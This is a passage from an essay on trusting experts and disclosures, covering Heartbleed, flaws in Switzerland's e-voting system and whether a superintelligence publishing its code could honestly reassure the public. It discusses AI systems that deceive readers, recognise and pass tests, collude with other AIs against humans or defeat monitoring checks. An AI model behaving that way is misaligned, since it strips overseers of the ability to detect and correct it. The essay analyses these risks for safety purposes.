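He also points out that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If a newspaper relies on a regulator, the regulator on an auditor, and the auditor on the company's word, nobody has checked anything, however respectable they all are.

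### Choosing which expert to believe

Delegating to experts is harder when they disagree, as when one engineer says that a published voting system is safe and another says it is not. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts and considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

A novice faced with two engineers who disagree could start by listening to them argue. Most of the technical claims will mean little to the novice, but he or she may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman regards this as some evidence of expertise, but warns that a well-coached speaker can fake it. In Brennan and Nguyen's interview *Trust, Expertise and Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen mentions a study in which jurors tended to trust clear, confident witnesses, while the real experts kept adding qualifications.

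The novice could also count how many other engineers take each side, but the count means little if they are copying each other, as a guru's followers do. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If each engineer would catch half of all unsafe systems, one clean verdict should raise the novice's confidence from 50% to 67%, and clean verdicts from five engineers working separately should raise it to 97%. If four of the five only repeat the first, confidence should stay at 67%.

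Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. One possible exception is an engineer who repeats a colleague's verdict after choosing that colleague for her excellent record. The repetition is at least evidence about the colleague, though it is not a second reading of the code.

Credentials, Goldman's third kind of evidence, reflect what other experts think of these two experts. They are easy to look up, but Nguyen points out that people who pursue signals of quality can rise faster than people who pursue quality itself. The novice would also have to know whether the institution that awarded the credential is any good.

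It is often much easier for a novice to find out who pays an expert than to spot a bias that a whole field shares. On funding, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone standing in the right place on the right day can see whether the prediction was correct. If one of the engineers has previously reported flaws that the manufacturers then confirmed, the novice can give that engineer's warning more weight without following the reasoning. It is harder to build a record of correctly judging systems safe, because a hidden flaw may never be discovered.

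Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and the title of a later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, suggests giving up on the problem. But the tests can be useful without being conclusive. The test of interests alone would have given investors a reason to discount the advice of the Wall Street analysts who kept recommending Enron.

### When everyone assumes that someone else has looked

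All of this assumes that some expert has read the disclosure. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people willing and able to examine it. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open-source, but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation and felt that people had become less inclined to contest its results. This is only the developers' impression of a single model, but it suggests that people can accept a model's results because it is open to checking, even when few people have checked it.

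The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL had far worse consequences. OpenSSL is free software that a large share of the world's websites use to encrypt their traffic, and anyone can read its source code. One of its features let a computer confirm that a connection was still working by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent about 64,000, and get back those characters followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

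A volunteer wrote the OpenSSL feature that contained the Heartbleed bug, and a member of the project reviewed it and missed the mistake. The code was released in March 2012. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company found the flaw independently about two years later. During that time, some of the richest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL, which received around $2,000 a year in donations.

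Open-source programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A competent programmer who studied the relevant lines had a good chance of spotting this bug, but very few people studied them. The detection probability of a public disclosure therefore depends on both whether a competent person looks and how likely that person is to spot the flaw. If a good reader would catch a flaw nine times in ten, but there is only a one in ten chance that such a person reads that part of the code, the detection probability is 9%.

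Users of OpenSSL could see that others trusted it, and may have taken this as a sign that somebody had checked the code. They would have been about as confident if nobody had ever read it. Outsiders did eventually find the flaw, though, and keeping the code secret would probably not have helped them find it sooner.

Kemper and Kolkman add that too few people have the skills to review such models, and that reviewers may share the developers' assumptions. When the United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, it was well qualified because it used the same type of model, but this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type was the right one.

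### The flaw in Switzerland's voting system

People read the source code of Swiss Post's online voting system to look for flaws. In 2017 the Swiss government decided to require providers of the most advanced kind of voting system to publish their source code, and Swiss Post did so on 7 February 2019. IPC's *error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019) reports that the code was already certified when it was published, and that more than 3,000 hackers from around the world joined a public test of the system.

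People who studied the code and its documentation found the serious flaws. To keep votes secret, the system passes them through several servers, each of which shuffles and re-encrypts them. Each server must also supply a mathematical proof that it has not changed any votes. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, explains how a dishonest server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed. The proof used cryptographic commitments, which work like the sealed envelope containing the tax office's audit rule. These are secure only if nobody knows a certain relation between the numbers used to make them. Swiss Post's system let a server choose those numbers so that it knew the relation, and the server could then change what it had committed to without being detected.

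The supplier said the system already contained code for choosing the numbers safely. As far as Haines and colleagues know, none of the official audits noticed that the system wasn't using it.

A second weakness affected the codes that voters used to check their own votes. Each voter received a sheet of secret codes by post, and the system sent back the codes for the options it had recorded. Haines and colleagues found that malicious software on the voter's computer could submit a meaningless vote and still obtain the right codes. A voter who checked carefully would have found that all the codes matched, even though their vote was lost.

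The authorities responded quickly. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) announced on 12 March that the new system did not meet the legal requirements, but that the one already in use in four cantons was unaffected. Seventeen days later, the Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) reported the second weakness, which also concerned a key part of the older system. Swiss Post withdrew that system from the 19 May vote. The Chancellery had no indication that anyone had manipulated past votes. The same supplier's software was running an election in New South Wales at the time, and Lewis's *Evoting security research* records that officials there had to install an emergency patch.

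Delegation worked here. A few people read the code and millions of voters benefited, because people nobody had appointed found what the appointed auditors had missed. The number of participants did not matter much. The official intrusion test produced sixteen accepted findings, none a major risk, while Haines and colleagues were a small team and had inspected only a small part of the code.

The legal right to examine the code mattered more. Swiss rules entitled anyone to examine and run it and to publish studies of it, but Swiss Post attached conditions, including a delay before publishing any vulnerability. Haines and colleagues would not accept these terms and worked from an unofficial copy circulating online. The older system had been in use since 2016 without the same public scrutiny, and one of its weaknesses became known only when they read its successor's code.

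Swiss Post now tests its system every year and pays people who find faults. In 2026 they reported six weaknesses, none critical, and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one as high-risk. A clean result from this test is better evidence than the certificate was in 2019, because outsiders have shown that they can find serious flaws in this system and make them public.

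### When expert assurance is not enough

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a stricter view of elections in March 2009, ruling that citizens must be able to check the essential steps reliably and without special expertise. About two million Germans had voted in the 2005 federal election on machines that stored votes only in electronic memory, so neither voters nor polling officials could check that the count was right. A federal institute had tested a sample machine, but the court held that this could not make up for what citizens could not see. The court let the 2005 result stand because it had no evidence that the machines had made mistakes.

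Hardwig could agree that it was rational to believe the institute and still accept the ruling. The court was deciding what citizens are entitled to, which is a separate question from what they have reason to believe. An election's result has to convince the losers, who may not trust experts appointed by the government they were trying to remove.

The ruling's standard would not work in medicine, since few patients could check the essential steps of a drug trial. But it does not require voters to understand a machine's software, and it allows machines that also print a paper record. Voters could check the paper before casting it, and anyone could watch officials count the papers by hand. When ordinary people can verify a result themselves, they do not need to rely on whoever read the code.

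### Whether experts should have to explain themselves

Some philosophers think that explaining everything to the public makes experts worse at their work. O'Neill argued in 2002 that people may massage the truth when they know everything they write will become public. Nguyen adds in *Transparency is Surveillance* that an honest expert may do more damage by acting only on reasons the public can understand, and so lose the benefit of knowing more than the public does.

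His example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely by how much of their money reached the people they were meant to help. Charities competed for better ratings by spending less on staff and equipment, and beyond a certain point this made them less effective. Yet the measure sounds sensible to donors, and Nguyen used the ratings himself. A safety evaluator who had to justify every judgement to the general public might similarly stick to test scores and drop a well-founded suspicion that was hard to put into words.

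Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, which depend on the same unexplained judgements as expertise does, and he recommends it where the stakes are high and corruption is likely. Elections meet both conditions, and advanced AI might too.

In a 2018 paper on the ethics of science communication, the philosopher Stephen John made a different objection, arguing that openness can destroy trust that was well placed. Many people have a false picture of how good science works. If they see scientists arguing, discarding data or making judgement calls, they may conclude that something is wrong even when the work is sound. Emails stolen from climate researchers in 2009 had this effect on some readers.

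O'Neill's work suggests a reply to both. Under what she calls intelligent accountability, experts explain themselves to people with the time and experience to judge them, so they don't have to simplify their reasons until everyone can follow them. The public instead needs evidence about whether the experts are honest, competent and reliable, and most of Goldman's tests use that kind of evidence. A safety evaluator, for example, could leave its argument technical and also publish who paid for the work and how often its past warnings proved correct.

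John's objection is harder to answer, because he also wants people to trust the trustworthy. If scientists hide the untidy parts of sound work, the public may well form correct beliefs. But careless scientists can do the same, and the public would trust them just as much. So even when the science is good, the public's confidence is right only by luck. It would be better to teach people what normal science looks like, though that is slow and some will still misread it.

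### Trust in science that uses AI

The philosophers Inkeri Koskinen and Uwe Peters disagree about whether scientists can trust results from AI systems whose workings nobody can follow. Koskinen argues that science depends on researchers trusting one another, which is reasonable only if someone can take informed responsibility for each result. When an opaque AI classifies a large dataset, no one can explain why it classified a given case as it did. In her view, the AI itself is not a suitable object of trust either, so scientists have no one and nothing they can appropriately trust for the result.

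In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies to Koskinen with an argument much like Zerilli's about double standards. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to the plaques she noticed, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses, but she can't give a complete account of what went on in her brain. If Koskinen requires a complete account, no scientist is trustworthy. If she doesn't, an AI system with good explanation software might supply much the same evidence as the radiologist.

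Besides accuracy, Peters wants developers to design their models with scientists, have AI experts validate them, keep monitoring them, and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to how the models work. Developers can test an explanation, for instance by masking the part of an image that supposedly mattered and checking whether the model's performance drops. He thinks the degree of trust should depend on how much uncertainty remains.

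Peters has the better argument about systems that classify scans, because researchers can compare the results with what later happens to patients. But his conditions still involve delegation, since scientists must rely on the AI experts who validate the model. The tests he lists also assume that a model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. That assumption is reasonable for a scan classifier, but much less so for a system that can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it.

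### When the readers are machines

In every case so far, a person could follow the evidence once they looked at it. There might be no person who could follow a superintelligence's weights, in which case people would probably ask other AI systems to examine them. This has advantages, because those systems could read everything, including the equivalent of the lines in OpenSSL that hardly anyone looked at.

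But people would then need a reason to believe the AI readers. They could ask a second AI to examine the first and a third to examine the second, without ever reaching a system they could assess themselves. Such a chain could meet Hardwig's condition by ending with a machine that has the evidence, but people would have difficulty knowing whether that machine reports the evidence truthfully.

Suppose people are 50% confident that a superintelligence is trustworthy and 50% confident that an AI reader is honest. An honest reader would catch 90% of faults, while a dishonest one would always report finding none. The value of a report of no faults depends on how likely the reader is to be honest if the superintelligence is not trustworthy. If different developers built the two by different methods, that chance might still be 50%. If the same developer trained both in the same way, whatever went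 wrong with one probably went wrong with the other, and the chance might be only 10%.

| Reader | Chance that the reader is honest if the superintelligence is untrustworthy | Detection probability | Confidence after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be honest | 100% | 0.90 | 91% |
| Unrelated AI | 50% | 0.45 | 65% |
| AI built in the same way | 10% | 0.09 | 52% |

Clean reports from five AIs that fail independently would raise confidence to about 95%. Clean reports from five copies of one AI would raise it barely more than a single report would, as with the guru's followers. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, because AI models from competing companies learn from much of the same text and may share blind spots, as the reviewers of Pensim2 may have. The regress is therefore harmful when the readers are as hard to assess as the system they read and are likely to fail together.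 Adding readers then makes the process look more thorough without making it much more likely to expose an untrustworthy system.

People can stop the regress if they can check what a reader reports. Haines and colleagues published examples of false proofs that passed Swiss Post's verification, along with the code, so that others could run the check. Confirming the flaw took much less than the rare skill needed to find it. Similarly, an AI reader could provide an input that makes a superintelligence break its promises, and people could test it in a secure setting without trusting the reader.

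A reader's report that it found no problems is harder to check, because the reader cannot demonstrate this in the same way. It could sometimes supply a mathematical proof that a system has a desirable property, and a small, well-tested program could verify that proof line by line. People would still have to decide whether the proof covered the right property and the real system. Swiss Post's system came with a formal security proof, but Haines and colleagues found that the code did not provide the guarantees the proof assumed.

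Faults planted in a disclosure could test AI readers as well as human ones. People could count how many an AI found without having the skill to find them. This would give the AI a track record, though a dishonest AI might report the planted faults to earn trust and stay silent about the one that mattered. The test is more convincing if the AI cannot tell which faults people already know about.

Independent readers also need access that the discloser cannot withdraw. METR feared losing access to companies if it criticised their redactions, whereas the researchers who embarrassed Swiss Post had legal backing and a copy of the code.

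## Whether a superintelligence's disclosure would reassure the public

Suppose one of the two superintelligences publishes its code, weights and values, and people have no AI reader whose verdict they can check. The following argument concludes that the public would be reassured whichever of the two it was:

1. No human institution could evaluate the disclosure well enough to tell a trustworthy superintelligence from an untrustworthy one.
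2. The public's confidence responds to features that do not depend on evaluation, such as how clear a disclosure is or who endorses it.
3. A superintelligence could shape those features.
4. So the public would become confident whether or not the superintelligence deserved it.

The conclusion combines two claims. The first, that the public's confidence would be unwarranted, follows if nobody can tell the machines apart. The second, that the public would become confident, is a prediction about how people behave, and it would be wrong if people were equally wary of both machines.

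No experiment has tested a superintelligence. The claim that nobody could evaluate one rests on argument and on comparisons with simpler systems. The claims about the public's confidence and an AI's influence over it have some experimental support, but only from studies of people's responses to much weaker AI.

### Reading the code of something cleverer

*AGI Ruin* (2022), on the website of the AI safety institute MIRI, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In one item, he imagines a world with twenty superintelligences. He expects them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, partly because "humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences".

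He makes this remark in passing, but other items on the list support it. Nobody knows what is going on inside a large neural network's tables of numbers. People can't foresee every option a cleverer system will consider, or trace all the consequences of its actions. A system that understands its situation can also behave in ways that deceive observers, including about how clever it is.

Yudkowsky also imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even an accurate design would not show them why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. If someone built it, they could feel the cold air, so a test can sometimes show people what a machine does when its design can't. But a short test reveals only quick effects. Twentieth-century engineers understood the design very well, yet chemists took decades to realise that the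 gases in many cooling machines could damage the ozone layer.

A system can be hard to understand even when it is less intelligent than the people studying it. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have mapped the connections between these neurons, but after years of effort they still could not explain most of what the worm's nervous system does. The essay adds that even a perfect reading of an AI might miss changes the AI had made to the outside world before it opened itself to inspection.

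Barstad (2022), in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, imagines asking a superintelligence for the source code of a safe AI, written to be as easy as possible for people to verify. An untrustworthy superintelligence would know what people hoped to see. Its answer "would look really helpful", and people could not easily tell it from a trustworthy superintelligence's answer. Barstad is discussing code that the system writes for another AI, but the point applies just as well to a statement of its own values, which it also writes. It applies less directly to the system's weights, which come from training.

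One reader objected that people may know so little about building safe AI that nothing would look helpful to them. Barstad replied that developers would probably keep adjusting a system until they could no longer see anything wrong with its answers. The visible faults might therefore be gone by the time the public read a disclosure, and nobody would know about the others.

Still, Barstad thinks some things are harder to fake than others. A false proof of a mathematical conjecture is much harder to pass off than a false promise. People could also put related requests to separate copies of a system and compare the answers. Another reader of the essay pointed out that any single check may have a flaw that the superintelligence sees and people don't, but thought many imperfect checks could be useful together.

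Suppose five checks each have a 20% chance of exposing an untrustworthy superintelligence, and they fail independently. Together they would expose it 67% of the time, so if a superintelligence passed all five, people's confidence that it is trustworthy should rise from 50% to 75%. But an untrustworthy one that knew about the checks might be able to defeat all of them. If there is an even chance of that, confidence should rise to only about 60%.

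So the first premise is false if it means that people could learn nothing. Whether they could learn enough depends on what they want to hand over to the machine. Confidence of 75% might be enough to let it plan bus routes, which people can change back. For a decision that nobody could reverse, they might want 99%. If they started at 50%, reaching that would require checks that catch 99 of every 100 untrustworthy machines.

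### Programs that read each other's code

Some results in game theory look more hopeful because they show that agents can cooperate by reading each other's code. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains them using the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners serve two years each if both stay silent, and three years each if both inform on the other. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Each prisoner saves a year by informing, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve three years instead of two.

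In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Staying silent counts as cooperating and informing as defecting. As Oesterheld explains in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Tennenholtz's solution was a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither could do better by switching to a different one. But an extra space in one copy would make both defect.

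*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed the need for identical code. Its FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. "Both FairBots cooperate" meets this condition because a proof of it would make them cooperate.

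Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limited the length of the proofs such programs could look for. One of their programs cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Against an opponent that always defects, a limit of ten characters is too short for even this simple proof, so the program cooperates and the opponent exploits it. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

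People who trust a superintelligence because they found nothing alarming in its code are like the program that cooperates unless it can prove, in ten characters or fewer, that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues also describe the opposite program, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit this program, but with the same ten-character limit it would defect even against one that always cooperates. A cautious public would similarly reject a trustworthy superintelligence.

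*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies players who see only part of each other's programs. It proves that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, this partial view makes no difference to which outcomes are stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. The theorem requires both players to have this ability, whereas here only the superintelligence might. But part of the reasoning still applies. If a superintelligence can change what it does without changing what people see, people cannot make their response depend on what it does.

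The programs in these games are also far easier to read than a neural network. To let AI agents respond to each other's strategies, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents those strategies as ordinary code, because one network can't interpret another's millions of parameters.

Even ordinary code can be hard to use. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the programs received each other's source code. The top three did not use it and played at random. In Glass's own game, each strategy is a short document in plain language. One player at a time decides whether to share some money with another or keep it all, and a language model works out what that player's document implies. Of nine strategies, the one that always kept the money finished last, because players using almost any other strategy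 read its document and refused to share with it.

But in Glass's game, the language model carries out whatever a document prescribes, so a document that prescribes generosity can't lead to selfish actions. Nothing comparable makes a superintelligence follow its statement of values.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two superintelligences could use these methods with each other, but that people could not use them with a superintelligence, because each side has to understand the other's mind. Openness might even help superintelligences cooperate against people. Yudkowsky imagines one AI checking another's designs for flaws. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approved the designs, and the checker could verify this commitment.

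In experiments with simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more cooperation, which they treat as a model of collusion. If real systems behaved similarly, publishing every AI's code for other AIs to examine might make those examiners less reliable.

### What the public's confidence depends on

The experiments on present-day AI give the second premise mixed support. Worthless links raised people's trust in search results, but a clear chart that exposed a lending model's bias lowered their trust in the model. People seem to use what they can evaluate and rely on other signs when they can't. If nobody could evaluate a superintelligence's disclosure, people would have only those other signs.

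Surveys suggest what some of those signs are. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) cites an international study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. In that study's statistical model, people's trust in AI was linked more strongly to their confidence in the organisations that develop AI and the rules that govern it (a coefficient of 0.62) than to the benefits they expected (0.23) or their knowledge of AI (0.11).

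This fits the idea that most people do not judge AI by evaluating it themselves. But a survey like this cannot easily show that confidence in the rules causes trust in AI, since people who like AI may give favourable answers to both sets of questions. Relying on regulators can be sensible, but only if they can evaluate the system themselves.

The same figures also give some reason to doubt that publishing would reassure people. If people care most about who oversees AI, a superintelligence's account of itself might do little to reassure them until a regulator endorsed it.

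Trust in public institutions does not automatically carry over to AI either. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament. But in the KPMG study, Romanians' trust in AI averaged 4.1 out of 7, slightly above the Danes' 3.8. Lucau and colleagues compare only two countries, and the surveys took place at different times.

They also found that 48% of Danes had recently used generative AI, compared with 18% of Romanians, even though Danes did not trust AI more. People might likewise come to depend on a useful superintelligence without feeling reassured about it, like the customers in Baier's example who keep buying from a shop they no longer trust.

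A public might also distrust anything a superintelligence published. Some people would reason, correctly, that a dangerous machine would also publish something reassuring. Others might follow their political party. Suppose, for illustration, that a party with 40% of voters endorses the machine, and that 80% of its voters feel reassured but only 20% of everyone else does. Then 44% of all voters would feel reassured. Their confidence could be unwarranted even without being widespread, since the party might have endorsed the machine whether it was safe or dangerous. The superintelligence might not need a majority anyway, if one government or company was willing to give it what it wanted.

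People might instead listen to experts who dissent. But on a subject this controversial, some expert would probably object to either machine. If the chance of a prominent objection is 90% for the trustworthy machine and 95% for the untrustworthy one, hearing an objection should lower people's confidence that a machine is trustworthy from 50% to only about 49%. Dissent would be useful to the public if experts objected much more often to the untrustworthy machine, but to do that, the experts would have to be able to tell the two apart.

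### Whether an AI could make itself more convincing

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that AI can persuade people of false claims by giving explanations for them. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI told them whether the statement was true, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, and they could change their answer. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

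Danry and colleagues generated the explanations with GPT-3, an early language model. They had it complete "This is true because…" and "This is false because…", which gave them honest and deceptive explanations for the same statements. They then selected explanations that were relevant and coherent.

A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

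Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. Ratings moved 0.40 points further after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one for true headlines, and 0.29 points further for false ones. But they had not planned this comparison, and they measured how far each rating moved regardless of direction. Someone who starts by rating a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. If people's first guesses were mostly on the right side, deceptive explanations had more room to move their ratings, and the result may be weak evidence of which explanations were more convincing.

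Participants did evaluate some of what they read, believing a false headline 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation did not logically support it than when it did. In the copier experiment, by contrast, an empty reason seemed to work as well as a real one. Such scrutiny would still offer little protection against a superintelligence, which would presumably avoid obvious logical mistakes. People who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation.

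Explaining a headline is different from describing oneself. The participants also had little at stake and no critic to point out the AI's mistakes, whereas journalists, rival companies and other AIs would scrutinize what a superintelligence published. But GPT-3 is primitive by present standards, and it had no aim of its own to advance by persuading anyone. A superintelligence could write a different version for every reader and keep whichever worked best. It might also show none of the nervousness that can give away a human liar.

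A superintelligence would have less control over who endorsed it but could still influence that. A cure for a common cancer would probably do more for its reputation than any document. The cure would be good evidence of competence but not of good intentions, because an untrustworthy superintelligence might also be able to produce it.

So the third premise is plausible if it means that a superintelligence could influence people's confidence. But the evidence does not show that it could make most people confident despite determined opposition.

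### The honest superintelligence's problem

A trustworthy superintelligence would struggle to reassure the public through disclosure, because an untrustworthy one could publish something that looks just as good. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If half the cars work and the buyer can't tell which, a car is worth $5,000 on average, so the buyer should refuse. An honest salesman with a working car then loses a sale that would have benefited both of them. He can't fix this by promising that the car works, because a dishonest salesman would make the same promise.

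They think a superintelligence would be more like a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. It might keep its promises to those who could tell whether it meant them, but people would not be able to tell.

If the public was reassured anyway, the trustworthy superintelligence would gain the trust it wanted, but for the wrong reason. People would be right about it only by luck. This could do harm later even if the superintelligence kept every promise. If people trusted it because of what it published, and all went well, they would probably be more willing to trust the next one on the same basis.

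### What it could do besides publishing

An honest superintelligence could start by telling readers what they cannot check. It might point out that people can run its weights and compare the answers with the published ones, but cannot tell from the weights what it will do once they can no longer switch it off. An untrustworthy superintelligence could give the same warning, so the warning would not show which machine was honest. It could still help, because readers who took it seriously would lower their confidence in either machine to what the evidence supports.

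The public might not take a superintelligence's warning about its own weaknesses seriously. Admitting weakness can sound honest, and some readers might trust the machine more because of it. Researchers could test this in the same way as planted faults, by including the warning in only half the copies of a safety report.

A superintelligence could also offer tests that it might fail. But Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters bad behaviour only if the machine can't distinguish a test from real use. This condition is hard to meet with a superintelligence, which may notice details that the testers missed.

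The superintelligence could supply better tools for examining it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people could not tell whether the tools were real, but researchers could test some of them by training small models with hidden aims and checking whether the tools found them. A tool that found the aim in eighteen of twenty models could clearly detect some hidden aims. It might still fail on the superintelligence that designed it, perhaps because the superintelligence intended it to, so people would have more reason to trust tools they had built themselves.

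Agreeing to penalties might mean little, because nobody may be able to punish a superintelligence once it is powerful. It would have to accept limits before then, for example by agreeing to run only in data centres that people can switch off and to take on only work that they can undo.

Some limits on a superintelligence are much easier to inspect than its mind. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that a commitment can be credible if it relies on a mechanism simple enough for outsiders to understand. If three governments each held a key to a data centre's power supply, engineers could examine the locks without reading the model's weights, though there might still be ways round the locks that they had not thought of.

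Agreeing to such limits is weak evidence of good intentions, because a patient, untrustworthy machine would agree too and wait for a better opportunity. The limits help mainly by reducing what people could lose. Suppose the harm from trusting an untrustworthy superintelligence would be 99 times the benefit of trusting a trustworthy one. People should then be at least 99% confident before they trust it. If the limits cut the harm to three times the benefit, 75% confidence would be enough. The five imperfect checks could provide that if they did fail independently.

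An honest superintelligence might do more good by asking for less power than by publishing more. But people could die if limits on its power delayed medicines it would have developed safely.

### Whether unwarranted reassurance wrongs people

Suppose the trustworthy superintelligence reassures people anyway, tells them only the truth, and later keeps its word. Experiments can't settle whether it has wronged them, so the question has to be argued.

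One view is that the superintelligence has done nothing wrong, because it told no lies and caused people to believe something true. When a pilot tells nervous passengers that turbulence is harmless, few of them can check, and nobody thinks the pilot has mistreated them. But the passengers have evidence besides the pilot's word. They know that airlines train pilots, that inspectors examine aircraft, and that crashes are rare and make the news. In the superintelligence example, people would have no comparable evidence.

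The purpose of the reassurance also matters. The pilot only wants the passengers to feel better, and they will stay on the plane either way. A superintelligence might be asking people to hand over decisions they are entitled to make themselves. Manson and O'Neill's patient who signs a thirty-page form without understanding it has not really consented to the operation, even if the surgeon is excellent. A public that agreed to give a superintelligence control because its disclosure was reassuring would be in much the same position, even if the superintelligence behaved well afterwards.

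How a superintelligence chooses its words also matters. A company that writes a clear summary may know that some readers will trust the company more than they should, but it writes clearly to help them understand. A superintelligence that tried a thousand versions and published the most soothing one would be managing readers' judgement rather than informing it, because that method works equally well whether or not the message is true. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether readers would be just as reassured if they knew how the text was chosen.

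A defender of the superintelligence could reply that soothing the public might save thousands of lives if people would otherwise refuse a safe cure. That could justify the reassurance in an emergency, as it might justify a lie, but people would still have grounds to complain about how they were treated. The untrustworthy superintelligence could give the same justification, and nobody reading it could tell that the emergency was invented.
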